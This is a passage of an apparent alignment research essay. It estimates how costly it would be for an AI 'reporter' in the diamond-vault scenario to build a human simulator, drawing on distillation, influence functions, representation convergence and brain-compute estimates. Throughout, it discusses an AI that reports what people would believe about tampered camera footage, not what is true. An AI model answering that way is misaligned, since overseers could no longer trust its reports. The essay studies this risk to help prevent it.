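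For a fitted line, a simple formula gives these slopes. For deep networks, researchers long relied on approximations that often predicted the results of retraining badly. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the slopes exactly by running training forward and then working backward through every update. To test the method, Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1 percent of the data, retrained, and compared the actual losses with the predictions. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for the fine-tuning of a language model with 2 billion weights. The best older methods reached only 0.25 for the image classifier and did no better than guessing for the language model.

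To reach this accuracy, each question needs its own backward pass, which brings the total to three to five times the computation of training. For the 70-billion-weight network, that would take 600 to 1,000 years on the same processor. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to share backward passes among 500 questions. They again removed 1 percent of the data and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss.

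| Backward passes for 500 questions | Image classifier | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (exact) | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

Sharing the work therefore greatly reduces accuracy. In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn (2026) proposes a method that does most of the computation before anyone chooses a question. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, predictions with an error of 0.1 would require advance computation of about 100 times that used in training, and storage for about 100 networks. Each prediction would then take about 100 times the computation of an ordinary answer. Gunn proves that the method works if the network's outputs are sufficiently stable when the data change slightly. The evidence that real networks meet this condition comes from a few experiments with microgpt, a minimal language model.

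Accuracy also falls as the change to the data grows. For the image classifier, Chen and colleagues found that removing 5 percent of the data instead of 1 percent reduced the exact method's correlation from 0.91 to 0.78. Even for small changes, a high influence score doesn't always show what a network learned from an example. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested several influence methods on the original training data of language models. High-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property the researchers were trying to trace.

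With some ordinary training methods, small changes in the data affect the result so erratically that no simple sum of influences can predict it. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could usually avoid this by training a network for a few hundred steps and treating that partly trained network as the starting point. This fits the earlier finding that networks become less sensitive to small disturbances soon after training starts.

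An AI that already had a human model might use influence functions to estimate what a person would believe about the diamond if they had never seen a film about camera tampering. But without a human model, the AI has no trained predictor to adjust. To predict an adult from an untrained brain, it would have to account for all of the data the person learned from, not just a small part of it.

### Networks that output weights

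A neural network could also learn to produce the result of training directly. A *hypernetwork* takes an input, such as a task description, and outputs another network's weights. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) traces the idea to Schmidhuber in 1992 and the name to Ha and colleagues in 2017. The small "genomic" network that generated a classifier of handwritten digits works in much the same way.

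To train a hypernetwork, a program has it output a set of weights, runs the target network with those weights, measures the errors, and works backward through the target network to adjust the hypernetwork. Each update therefore includes a forward and a backward pass through the target network. This is another example of amortized computation, because the trained hypernetwork can output new weights almost instantly, as *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) points out.

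Hypernetworks can also be harder to train than ordinary networks. According to *Acquiring and Adapting Priors for Novel Tasks via Neural Meta-Architectures* (2025), an early hypernetwork for image classifiers had far fewer weights to learn, but it trained more slowly than a standard classifier and gave worse results. A hypernetwork that predicted an adult's mind from their childhood would have to learn from many people's experiences and the beliefs they formed. If developers were hiding information about people from the AI, they would be withholding this data.

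### Training can carry out other computations

A better shortcut may yet be found, but there are strong reasons to think that none can work for every training run. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved that if some program can solve a learning problem from examples in polynomial time, a neural network of polynomial size can reach almost the same accuracy by gradient descent on one example at a time. "Polynomial" here means that the running time or network size grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

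Abbe and Sandon's proof shows how to build a network that imitates the program. Some of its weights act as memory, while other parts of the network compute the program's next step. They choose the starting weights so that training changes the memory correctly and leaves the rest alone. An example that the network already answers correctly would normally cause no update, so they add random bits to the inputs to keep the imitation going.

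A general shortcut for predicting the outcome of training would also be a shortcut for other programs, though this is an inference from their theorem. Someone could build the network that imitates a slow learning program, predict the outcome of its training, and read off the program's result without running either of them. Complexity theorists have proved that some computations cannot be sped up much. A shortcut for all training runs is therefore impossible, unless it saves no more time than the imitation adds.

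In *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* (2018), Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang proved a more direct result about much simpler learners, including the *support vector machine*, which separates two groups of examples with a straight boundary. In their construction, a weight of +1 means "true", −1 means "false" and 0 means "not yet set". The training examples act as instructions. Each pass through the data carries out one round of a computation, and the next pass starts from the result.

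Training examples can serve as instructions. In a simplified version of the learning rule with one weight, w, each example is a number z. Training adds z to w if w × z is less than 1 and otherwise leaves w unchanged. An example with z = 2 changes w from −1 to +1 but leaves it unchanged if it is already +1. A second example with z = −1 then changes w from +1 to 0. Together, the two examples erase the stored value, whether it was −1 or +1. Longer sequences can copy values and perform logical operations.

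With such sequences, training can carry out any computation that needs only a polynomial amount of memory. Even predicting whether the first weight will ever become positive is as hard as the hardest problems solvable with that much memory, such as determining who wins a generalized form of chess. Most researchers believe these problems have no fast general solution. Chatziafratis and colleagues argue that ordinary least squares can't support a construction like this, which is consistent with least squares having an exact formula.

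### Why ordinary training may be easier to predict

These theorems concern the worst case. Chatziafratis and colleagues choose the data and their order to encode a computation, and Abbe and Sandon choose the starting weights. Developers normally start from random weights and train on text that nobody designed to encode a computation. Even if the worst case is hard to predict, other cases may still be easy. For example, no fast method can predict what every program will do, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 quickly gives the result of a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to a million, which is 500,000,500,000.

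Training can also be predictable overall but not in detail. In the support vector machine construction, the weights end up close to a known point, and their small movements around it carry out the computation. A forecast of the loss could therefore be accurate without revealing the result of that computation.

Large batches make it harder for training to imitate other programs, because averaging hides what each example contributes. Suppose a network has to learn whether the number of switches turned on in an unknown subset is odd. Individual examples contain enough information to identify the subset, but the averages that gradient descent uses reveal almost nothing about it. Abbe and Sandon prove that gradient descent with large batches and a little noise can't learn this task in a reasonable time. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues,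 2021) shows that the limit depends on how precisely the computer stores the gradient. With batches of b examples, training can still imitate any learning program if the rounding error is below 1/(8b). For a batch of 4,096 examples, this takes about 15 bits of precision. With much coarser rounding, gradient descent can learn only what averages reveal. This restricts what the network can learn but doesn't provide a way to predict what it will learn.

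### What still requires the run

For ordinary large networks, then, the evidence comes mainly from the methods people have found so far.

| What the modeler wants to know | Best available shortcut | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The weights of a fitted line | Exact formula | The data |
| The average loss of a large network | Scaling law | Smaller training runs |
| The score on a particular test | Scaling law or learned predictor, with mixed reliability | Smaller runs or part of the full run |
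| The effect of removing a little data | Influence functions | A completed run and a large further computation |
| A new network's answer to a particular question | No reliable general method | The run itself, or a finished predictor to copy or adjust |

Predicting the exact network that training will produce from a given starting state would also require extreme precision, because a tiny error in forecasting early training could change the result as much as changing one bit of the starting weights. But most of an image classifier's answers stay the same after such a change, and no theorem rules out a fast way to predict those answers. No one has proved that trained weights are logically deep, either.

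An AI might use a scaling law to predict how often adults misjudge the vault's camera footage. But to imitate a person, the reporter has to predict whether someone would believe the diamond is there after seeing a particular recording. No known shortcut makes that kind of prediction from a description of learning alone, although a better theory of training could change this.

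## Are there cheaper ways to obtain what a predictor knows?

The lack of a shortcut for predicting training matters only to a modeler who has to start from a description of the learning. A modeler with access to the finished network can collect its answers and train a copy on them. Without that access, the modeler may still learn much of the same knowledge by studying the world the network learned about. Neither route requires modeling how the network learned. Similarly, an AI could acquire human knowledge by copying what people say and do, or by studying the world and perhaps arriving at the concepts people use.

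### Distillation

*Distillation* trains one network, the *student*, to reproduce the outputs of another, the *teacher*. With language models, it works as follows:

1. The training program gives the same text to both networks.
2. The teacher computes a probability for every possible next token.
3. The student does the same.
4. The program measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities and adjusts the student's weights to reduce it. The teacher's weights stay fixed.
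5. The program repeats this for billions of tokens.

The usual measure of the difference is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

D = Σ p log₂(p/q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum covers all possible tokens. Suppose the text is "The thief hid the diamond in the". The teacher gives "bag" a probability of 0.7, "car" 0.2 and "wall" 0.1, while the student gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The divergence is about 0.14 bits. Ordinary training would use only the word that actually came next. If that was "bag", the student would get no sign that "car" was twice as likely as "wall".

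Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, mention this extra information as one of several explanations for why distillation works, and note that researchers have not agreed on one. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens. With the usual estimate of 2N operations per token, their formula for the total computation becomes

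6NₛDₛ + 2NₜDₛ + 6NₜDₜ

where Nₛ and Nₜ are the numbers of weights in the student and the teacher, and Dₛ and Dₜ are the numbers of tokens used to train them. The first term is the student's training. The second is the computation for running the teacher on the student's tokens, and the third is the teacher's own training, which drops out if the teacher already exists.

Suppose the teacher is the 70-billion-weight network and the student has 7 billion weights and trains on a trillion tokens. Distillation then takes 1.8 × 10²³ operations, about 3 percent of the teacher's original training. The processor that would need 200 years to repeat that training could finish the distillation in about six, with more than three quarters of that time spent running the teacher. A student as large as its teacher needs 8N operations per token instead of 6N, so copying saves computation only if it uses less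 than three quarters as many tokens as ordinary training.

Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only when the student's training budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and the teacher already exists or has other uses. Developers who want a single model and have no teacher get a better result from the same computation by training the model directly. Copying therefore takes little computation mainly because someone has already done the original learning. This fits Bennett's point that a deep object is slow to produce but easy to copy.

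### Measured costs of copying

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares learning a skill with copying it. Alibaba's developers started with an 8-billion-weight model they had already trained on answers from larger models. They trained one version further by reinforcement learning on math and programming problems. They had another version write its own answers and trained it to match a larger teacher model's probabilities at each token.

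| Further training | GPU-hours | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% |
| Distillation | 1,800 | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% |

Distillation gave better scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, using a tenth of the processor time. The 1,800 hours it took don't include training the teacher.

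Creating a teacher model can take far longer than training smaller models to imitate it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training the reasoning model took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. That covers only the last stage, because R1 started from an existing model, DeepSeek-V3, which reportedly took another 2.8 million GPU-hours to train (*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, 2025). To pass on R1's reasoning ability, the developers fine-tuned six smaller models on 800,000 examples, with two or three passes through the data.

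A modeler who has the teacher's weights as well as its outputs can save even more. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) describes removing parts of a 15-billion-weight model and retraining the rest. The resulting models were half to a quarter the size of the original and needed up to 40 times fewer training tokens than models trained from scratch.

### What a copy can miss

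A student model can perform well without closely copying its teacher. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, tested students with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on 19 sets of tasks. Distillation improved the smaller students' average performance by up to 10 percent. But on math problems, better-performing students did not reliably agree with their teachers more often, and students that reached the right answer often used different reasoning steps from their teachers.

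A student model can also benefit from a teacher weaker than itself. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a student with 1.7 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, using 24 teachers. A teacher with 0.7 billion weights, trained on only 30 billion tokens, raised the student's average test accuracy by 1.3 percent when the student learned from both the teacher and the real text. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the one with 1.7 billion weights raised accuracy by 4.3 percent, but the one with 8 billion raised it by only 2.8 percent. Busbridge and colleagues saw a similar effect, which researchers call the *capacity gap*. Beyond some point, a better teacher is harder for the student to imitate and produces a worse student.

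*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that these differences often matter even to developers who only want a capable model, and that developers should report what a copy has lost as well as its test scores. A human simulator is an extreme case, because a student that improves on its human teachers simulates them less accurately.

A network trained to copy a predictor's outputs also learns mainly what those outputs reveal. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) suppressed abilities such as Korean or multiplication in a teacher network, then trained a new network on its outputs. The new network learned the abilities that the teacher still displayed but not the suppressed ones. (Subliminal learning is a partial exception.) Similarly, an AI that copied people's answers might miss knowledge that they never had reason to use.

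The inputs also matter, since a student trained on the teacher's answers only for ordinary cases may differ from the teacher on other cases. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that the choice of data helps determine how closely a student's probabilities match its teacher's.

In the vault example, the answers used to train the reporter are a sample of human behavior, so an AI with no other information about people could try to copy them. But the answers are yes or no, so 100,000 of them convey at most 100,000 bits. A direct translator also fits most of them as well as a human simulator does, so a network that imitates them might become a direct translator instead.

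### Centaur, a model of human choices

The largest attempt to copy human behavior in this way is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices, and wrote out each person's session as text. The tasks included choosing repeatedly between two slot machines, remembering letters, and predicting the weather from a set of cards. The dataset, Psych-101, contains about 254 million tokens.

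Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They left those weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15 percent of the original number. They trained the new weights to predict each person's next choice from the instructions and everything that had happened so far in the session. Training took about five days (120 GPU-hours) on a single A100 processor. At 16 bits each, the new weights take up about 1.7 billion bits, and someone who already has Llama needs to store only these.

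They tested Centaur on people whose data they had kept out of training, and on experiments that differed from those in the dataset. They report the average log probability each model gave to people's actual choices. The table converts these averages into probabilities.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
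| A choice among three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | – |

The psychologists' models are the standard ones for each type of experiment, such as models of how people weigh risks. Centaur predicted new people's choices better than these models in all but one experiment. The three-option task extended a two-option task from the dataset, and the dataset contained no logical reasoning experiments. A smaller version of Centaur, with 8 billion weights, did well on experiments close to its training data but was less reliable on unfamiliar ones.

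Part of Centaur's advantage comes from having the earlier choices in each session as input. In two experiments, Binz and colleagues had it predict each response without the others as input, and it did only about as well as the psychologists' models. The team estimated that the best possible model would do roughly twice as well under those conditions.

Other researchers disputed that Centaur simulates human thinking. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. Science (2025) reported critics' objections that Centaur could recall too many digits and respond at superhuman speed. A critical paper, also titled *Centaur*, calls the dataset valuable but disputes the model's contribution to a theory of the mind. Live Science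 covered a later study suggesting that the model may simply have been good at memorizing patterns.

These objections mostly concern whether Centaur explains the mind, which a human simulator doesn't have to do. But Centaur's excessive memory is also a problem for prediction. Someone watching the vault's footage may forget that a guard walked past the camera ten minutes earlier, and a simulator that doesn't forget such things would be wrong about what that person believes.

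Another reason Centaur took little compute to train is that Llama had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Without any fine-tuning, Llama predicted people's choices almost as well as the psychologists' models. If its original training used 15 trillion tokens, like that of the 70-billion-weight network in the earlier examples, Psych-101 added less than 0.002 percent to the total. Centaur therefore shows that adjusting an existing model of people can take little compute. Centaur can't be used to estimate how much compute an AI that has never had access to human text would need, because nobody has trained such an AI on Psych-101.

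### Convergence on shared representations

An AI might not need to copy people if learning about the same world leads to the same concepts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes a similar idea. A network's *representation* of an input is the list of numbers that one of its layers computes for it. The paper argues that the representations of different networks are becoming more alike as the networks improve, and are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

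Their most striking evidence is that as image models and language models get larger, they increasingly represent the same things as similar, even though they are trained on different kinds of data. An image model trained only on pictures of rings and coins, and a language model trained only on descriptions of them, might both place a diamond ring closer to a gold ring than to a coin.

Researchers compare the relations between inputs because they can't compare the numbers directly. Two networks may arrange the same information differently and use lists of different lengths. One common measure, *mutual k-nearest neighbors*, finds the k inputs that each network places closest to a given input and calculates the fraction that both networks share. If k is 3, and the nearest neighbors of a diamond are a ring, a crystal and a glass in one network and a ring, a crystal and a coin in the other, the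 overlap is two out of three. The final score is the average over all inputs.

Another measure, *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), uses the similarities between all pairs of inputs, including distant ones:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Kᵢⱼ and Lᵢⱼ are the similarities between inputs i and j in the two networks, after subtracting the average of each row and column. The result is 1 if the two tables are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated.

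*Model stitching* is a more practical test. Researchers run an input through the early layers of one network, convert the result with a simple trained layer, and pass it to the later layers of another network. If the combined network still works well, the two networks' representations contain much of the same usable information. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) calls stitching a rigorous test of whether representations are interchangeable.

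### Disputes over the evidence

Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. One reason is that long lists of random numbers are all about equally far from one another, so the similarity tables of two very wide, unrelated networks look almost the same and have a high CKA. Another is that researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and keep the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the larger networks have more chances of a high score by luck.

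To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled one network's inputs, so that a diamond in the first network might be paired with a bicycle in the second. They recalculated the scores each time and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend toward greater similarity largely disappeared for CKA and other measures of overall structure, but remained for measures based on nearest neighbors. The networks became more alike in which inputs they placed near each other, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues call this more limited claim the "Aristotelian" view.

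The correction may be too strong. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that applying it to the best match among many layers can remove a trend in CKA. They conclude that whether the overall structure converges is still an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* points out that the two kinds of measure also differ in more than scale, because one compares the identities of neighbors and the other compares distances.

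Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the scores. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the representations converge on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, argues that some of the measured similarity may reflect spurious correlations and suggests studying how models use their representations in tasks.

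Agreement on neighbors seems the best-supported part of the hypothesis. It would help an AI group objects roughly as people do, but might not be enough for borderline cases. For instance, an AI and a person could both place a real diamond near a glass copy without agreeing on how different the two objects are.

There are two more reasons this evidence may not apply to the vault. Most of it comes from models of pictures and text, while the vault's predictor forecasts the effects of actions, a setting that *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* describes as largely unexplored. People also wrote the text and chose what to photograph, so two models might agree partly because both learned from what people found worth recording. An AI that learned only from physical sensors would be a better test.

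Comparisons with the brain address the question more directly. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains share the common representation, then models should match brain activity more closely when they are larger, are trained on a wider range of tasks, or combine several kinds of data. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's representations matched brain activity better than Llama's did, so fine-tuning on human choices added some similarity to people that Llama's earlier training had not produced.

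### Natural abstractions

The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021, is a reason to expect shared concepts. It has three parts: for most physical systems, a small summary contains everything that matters to things far away; people's everyday concepts correspond to these summaries; and many different kinds of learner will discover them.

A gas is the standard example. It contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room can predict almost everything of interest about it from its temperature, pressure and volume. The positions of individual molecules also have effects, but these quickly become too mixed up to trace.

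A biased coin shows the same idea in exact form. Suppose a learner sees 1,000 tosses and wants to predict the next 1,000, without knowing the bias beforehand. The full sequence can take up to 1,000 bits to record, but the number of heads takes only about 10, and nothing else in the sequence helps with the prediction. In the language of information theory, if X is the first set of tosses, Y is the second and S is the number of heads in X, then

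I(X; Y | S) = 0

which means that X provides no further information about Y once S is known. Any learner with limited memory has a reason to keep S and discard the rest, whether it is a brain or a neural network.

The concept of a diamond may be similar. Its atoms stay together, so its position summarizes much of what a camera, a scale or a thief's hand will detect. An AI that predicts all of these would probably track that position even if it had learned nothing about people.

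The Platonic and natural abstraction hypotheses support each other but make different claims. Evidence that different networks place the same inputs near each other is consistent with natural abstractions, but doesn't show that the networks use small summaries or that those summaries match human concepts. Some human concepts also depend on facts about people. For example, "stolen" depends on rules of ownership, so two vaults with the same physical contents may differ in whether anything was stolen.

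### What a correct model of the world leaves out

Even complete agreement about the world would not be enough to give an AI a human simulator, because a simulator also has to predict people's false beliefs. A direct translator would only need to connect the AI's concepts to human words.

Matching words to an AI's concepts takes relatively little information. If an AI has a million concepts and each of 10,000 words corresponds to one of them, identifying the right concept takes about 20 bits per word, or 200,000 bits for all of them. This is a simplification, because people use words loosely and some words have no exact counterpart in the AI's model. But the estimate suggests that if concepts do converge, a direct translator could be fairly short to describe.

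Human mistakes and gaps in knowledge are different, because a more accurate model of the world contains fewer of them. A physicist's model of light correctly predicts that two lines in an optical illusion have the same length, but not that people will see one as longer. An AI that understands the vault's camera perfectly would know that the camera's software can replay old footage, but it would not know from this alone whether the person watching has heard of the trick.

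The AI could try to avoid this by modeling a generic observer, asking what a sensible reasoner could conclude from the footage without the AI's other knowledge. This doesn't require modeling a human upbringing and might match people's answers in many cases. If the footage shows a diamond and nothing seems unusual, both the observer and a person would say the diamond is there.

The two would differ where the footage contains clues that people overlook. A good reasoner might notice that the shadows do not move with the time of day and conclude that the recording is old. To predict that a person would miss this, the AI would have to correctly model the limits of the observer's attention, memory and knowledge, and the physical world alone doesn't determine those limits.

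Many kinds of learner may make some of the same mistakes, just as the image classifiers with different starting weights made many of the same errors. An AI might reproduce some human errors by training a small predictor on the limited evidence that people have. But it would have to know what that evidence is, and the predictor would share only the mistakes caused by missing evidence, not those caused by how human brains work.

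The answers used to train the reporter could supply some of the missing information. Suppose people's answers differ from the generic observer's in 2 percent of 100,000 cases. By the standard formula for the information in rare events, a list of these exceptions would take about 14,000 bits. If a short rule such as "people do not notice shadows" explained most of them, it would take fewer bits than the list and would also apply to new footage. If the exceptions had no simple pattern, the AI could memorize them without learning to predict any others.

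## What would it cost to model how a person learned?

An AI that could not copy people's knowledge might still try to rebuild it by simulating how a person learned. Nobody has done this, so we can only estimate the computation it would take from estimates of how much computation a brain performs and how long people take to learn. Suppose someone watches the vault's camera footage for ten seconds and says whether the diamond is there. By the central estimates, modeling those ten seconds takes about 10¹⁶ operations, and modeling the person's previous thirty years of life takes about 10²⁴.

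### How much computation a brain performs

Both figures come from a rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Carlsmith (2020) arrived at this rate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* after consulting more than 30 experts and comparing several methods.

The main method counts signals between brain cells. A brain cell, or *neuron*, sends brief electrical pulses called *spikes* to other neurons through connections called *synapses*. Each spike that arrives makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to send a spike of its own. The calculation goes as follows:

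1. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. An average neuron sends between 0.1 and 1 spikes per second. Many older estimates used 10 or even 100, but the brain's energy supply could not support such rates.
3. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes therefore reach synapses each second.
4. Modeling each arrival takes between 1 and 100 operations. The simplest model adds one number, the strength of the synapse, to a running total for the receiving neuron. The higher figure leaves room for the way a synapse's effect builds up and fades, and for learning.

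This gives between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. A computer also has to calculate when each neuron sends a spike, and Carlsmith estimates about the same range for that. One popular model of a neuron takes 13 operations per millisecond, which comes to about 10¹⁵ per second for 100 billion neurons.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and sees a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ are needed. The best evidence for such a high figure comes from Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained a neural network to imitate a detailed computer model of a single neuron. They needed a seven-layer network. Running one for every neuron in the brain would take about 2 × 10²¹ operations per second. But they were trying to predict the neuron's behavior very precisely, and expected that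 a smaller network could be enough.

The true requirement could also be lower than 10¹⁵. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that this many bricks are enough but not whether fewer would do.

Enough computation alone would not give anyone a working model of a brain. Researchers have had a map of the connections between neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, yet no simulation behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Carlsmith also estimated only the computation needed to match a typical brain's abilities, and reproducing a particular person's beliefs and mistakes could take more.

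### Ten seconds and thirty years

Thirty years is about 950 million seconds, so at 10¹⁵ operations per second, simulating that period takes about 10²⁴ operations. The total would be about 10²² if the brain needs only 10¹³ operations per second, and about 10²⁶ if it needs 10¹⁷.

Modeling the lifetime takes about 100 million times as many operations as modeling the ten-second answer, whichever rate is right, because the same rate applies to both. The ratio would be higher if modeling a brain takes more computation while it is learning than while it is only answering. Carlsmith points out that many tasks are over before the slower forms of learning, such as the growth of new synapses, can have any effect. A model of an upbringing would have to include these slower forms, which a model of a ten-second answer could leave out. If learning made each second take ten times as many operations to model,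 the ratio would be about a billion.

Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report that introduced the diamond and the camera, used Carlsmith's estimate in 2020 to try to forecast how much computation it would take to train an AI with transformative effects on society. As the research group Epoch AI explains, Cotra used six comparisons with biology, called *biological anchors*. One of them, the *lifetime anchor*, is the computation that a brain performs from birth to age 32. At Carlsmith's central rate, this is also about 10²⁴ operations.

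That is about a seventh of the 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations needed to train the 70-billion-weight network. A processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would need thirty years to run the simulation, but a thousand of them could finish in 11 days if they shared the work perfectly. At $2 an hour per processor, the rate DeepSeek used for its own training costs, simulating the thirty years would cost about $530,000, while the ten-second answer would cost about half a cent. Across Carlsmith's range, simulating the thirty years would cost anywhere from $5,000 to $50 million.

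If the central estimate is right and someone knew how to write the software, a large company could therefore afford to simulate one upbringing, but not a new one for every question. If the reporter ran a new simulation for each of 100,000 training questions, the total cost would be about $50 billion. If the simulated adult could be saved and reused, the company would pay for the upbringing only once. So unless something prevents saving, the computation in one brain is not enough to rule out this approach. The simulation also needs a starting state, a learning rule and something to learn from, and these could cost far more.

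### Rerunning evolution

Evolution produced the brain's starting state. Cotra's *evolution anchor* is the computation that all animals' nervous systems have performed since the first neurons appeared, about 10⁴¹ operations. According to CeSIA, a French AI safety organization, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time, and that the average one performed as many operations per second as a nematode, a tiny worm. If neurons have existed for about 600 million years, the total works out to about 5,000 operations per second for each animal, or a little less than one for each of the roughly 7,000 connections in the nematode *C. elegans*.

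Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 10 percent in the forecast. The anchor could be far too high, since engineers can search for a good design more deliberately than natural selection does. It could also be too low, because it counts only the computation inside nervous systems, and rerunning evolution would also require simulating the animals' bodies and surroundings.

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reviews such criticisms and proposes an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms of Cotra's method but still finds it useful for setting limits.

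The 10⁴¹ limit applies to a modeler who has to rediscover the brain's inherited plan by trial and error. An AI whose world model includes a human genome already has evolution's result, but nobody has estimated how much computation it would take to grow a simulated brain from that genome.

### What a person takes in

The simulated child also needs experiences, but people seem to use only a tiny fraction of what reaches their senses.

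Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behavior runs at about 10 bits per second. An expert typist copies 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and a record holder memorized one in 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 12 bits per second.

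These rates include only information that affects the result of a task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, pressing a different key changes the text and therefore counts, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not.

The senses take in far more. Zheng and Meister estimate that the six million color-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and that the optic nerve can carry at most about 100 million. *The restless brain* gives lower figures for the later stages, about a million bits per second leaving the eye and 10,000 reaching the layer of the visual cortex that receives the eye's signals.

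A person who absorbed 10 bits per second, day and night, would take in about 9.5 billion bits in thirty years. Adding the genome's 6.4 billion bits brings the total to about 16 billion, or 2 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister estimate that recording the strength of every synapse would take 500 trillion bits, about 30,000 times as many.

If this is right, an adult's knowledge has a much shorter description than the brain's connections suggest. But that description is a procedure for learning, so turning it into an adult who can answer questions may still require running the learning. The list of what the person took in would also be hard to produce, because what people notice depends on what they already know. A security engineer and a visitor looking at the same camera would take in different details. Unless the AI already had the list, it would have to simulate how the brain filters everything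 coming in from the senses.

The low rate may not apply to everything the brain learns. In The New York Times (2024), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepted the argument for conscious tasks but objected that including the unconscious signals people use to control their bodies would give a vastly higher figure. Zheng and Meister reply to a similar objection with the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose brains adapted to seeing a 40-degree range of angles instead of the full 180 degrees. Learning this takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The example shows that one kind of unconscious learning can involve little information, but it doesn't show how much people absorb when they learn to walk or to recognize a voice.

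A low rate might also mean that simulating an upbringing needs much less computation than the brain uses. At the central estimate, the brain performs about 10¹⁴ operations for every bit it absorbs. Zheng and Meister consider it an unsolved puzzle that so many neurons are involved in such slow behavior. If most of that activity is unnecessary for learning, someone might find a way to get the same result with far less computation.

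### How far current training methods are from a child

Children learn language from fewer than 100 million words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025). Large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. The 70-billion-weight network learned from 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many as a child.

Some researchers argue that children's other senses make up the difference. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a self-described speculative essay, rejects this explanation because most sensory input is repetitive and predictable. It adds that people who are deaf or blind often have normal reasoning ability, which would be surprising if learning depended on the quantity of sensory data.

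The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train the best language model on as many words as a child might hear. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a round with 32 entries. Most categories allowed 100 million words, which a model could go through up to ten times, and one allowed only 10 million. The text included children's stories, film subtitles and transcripts of adults talking to children.

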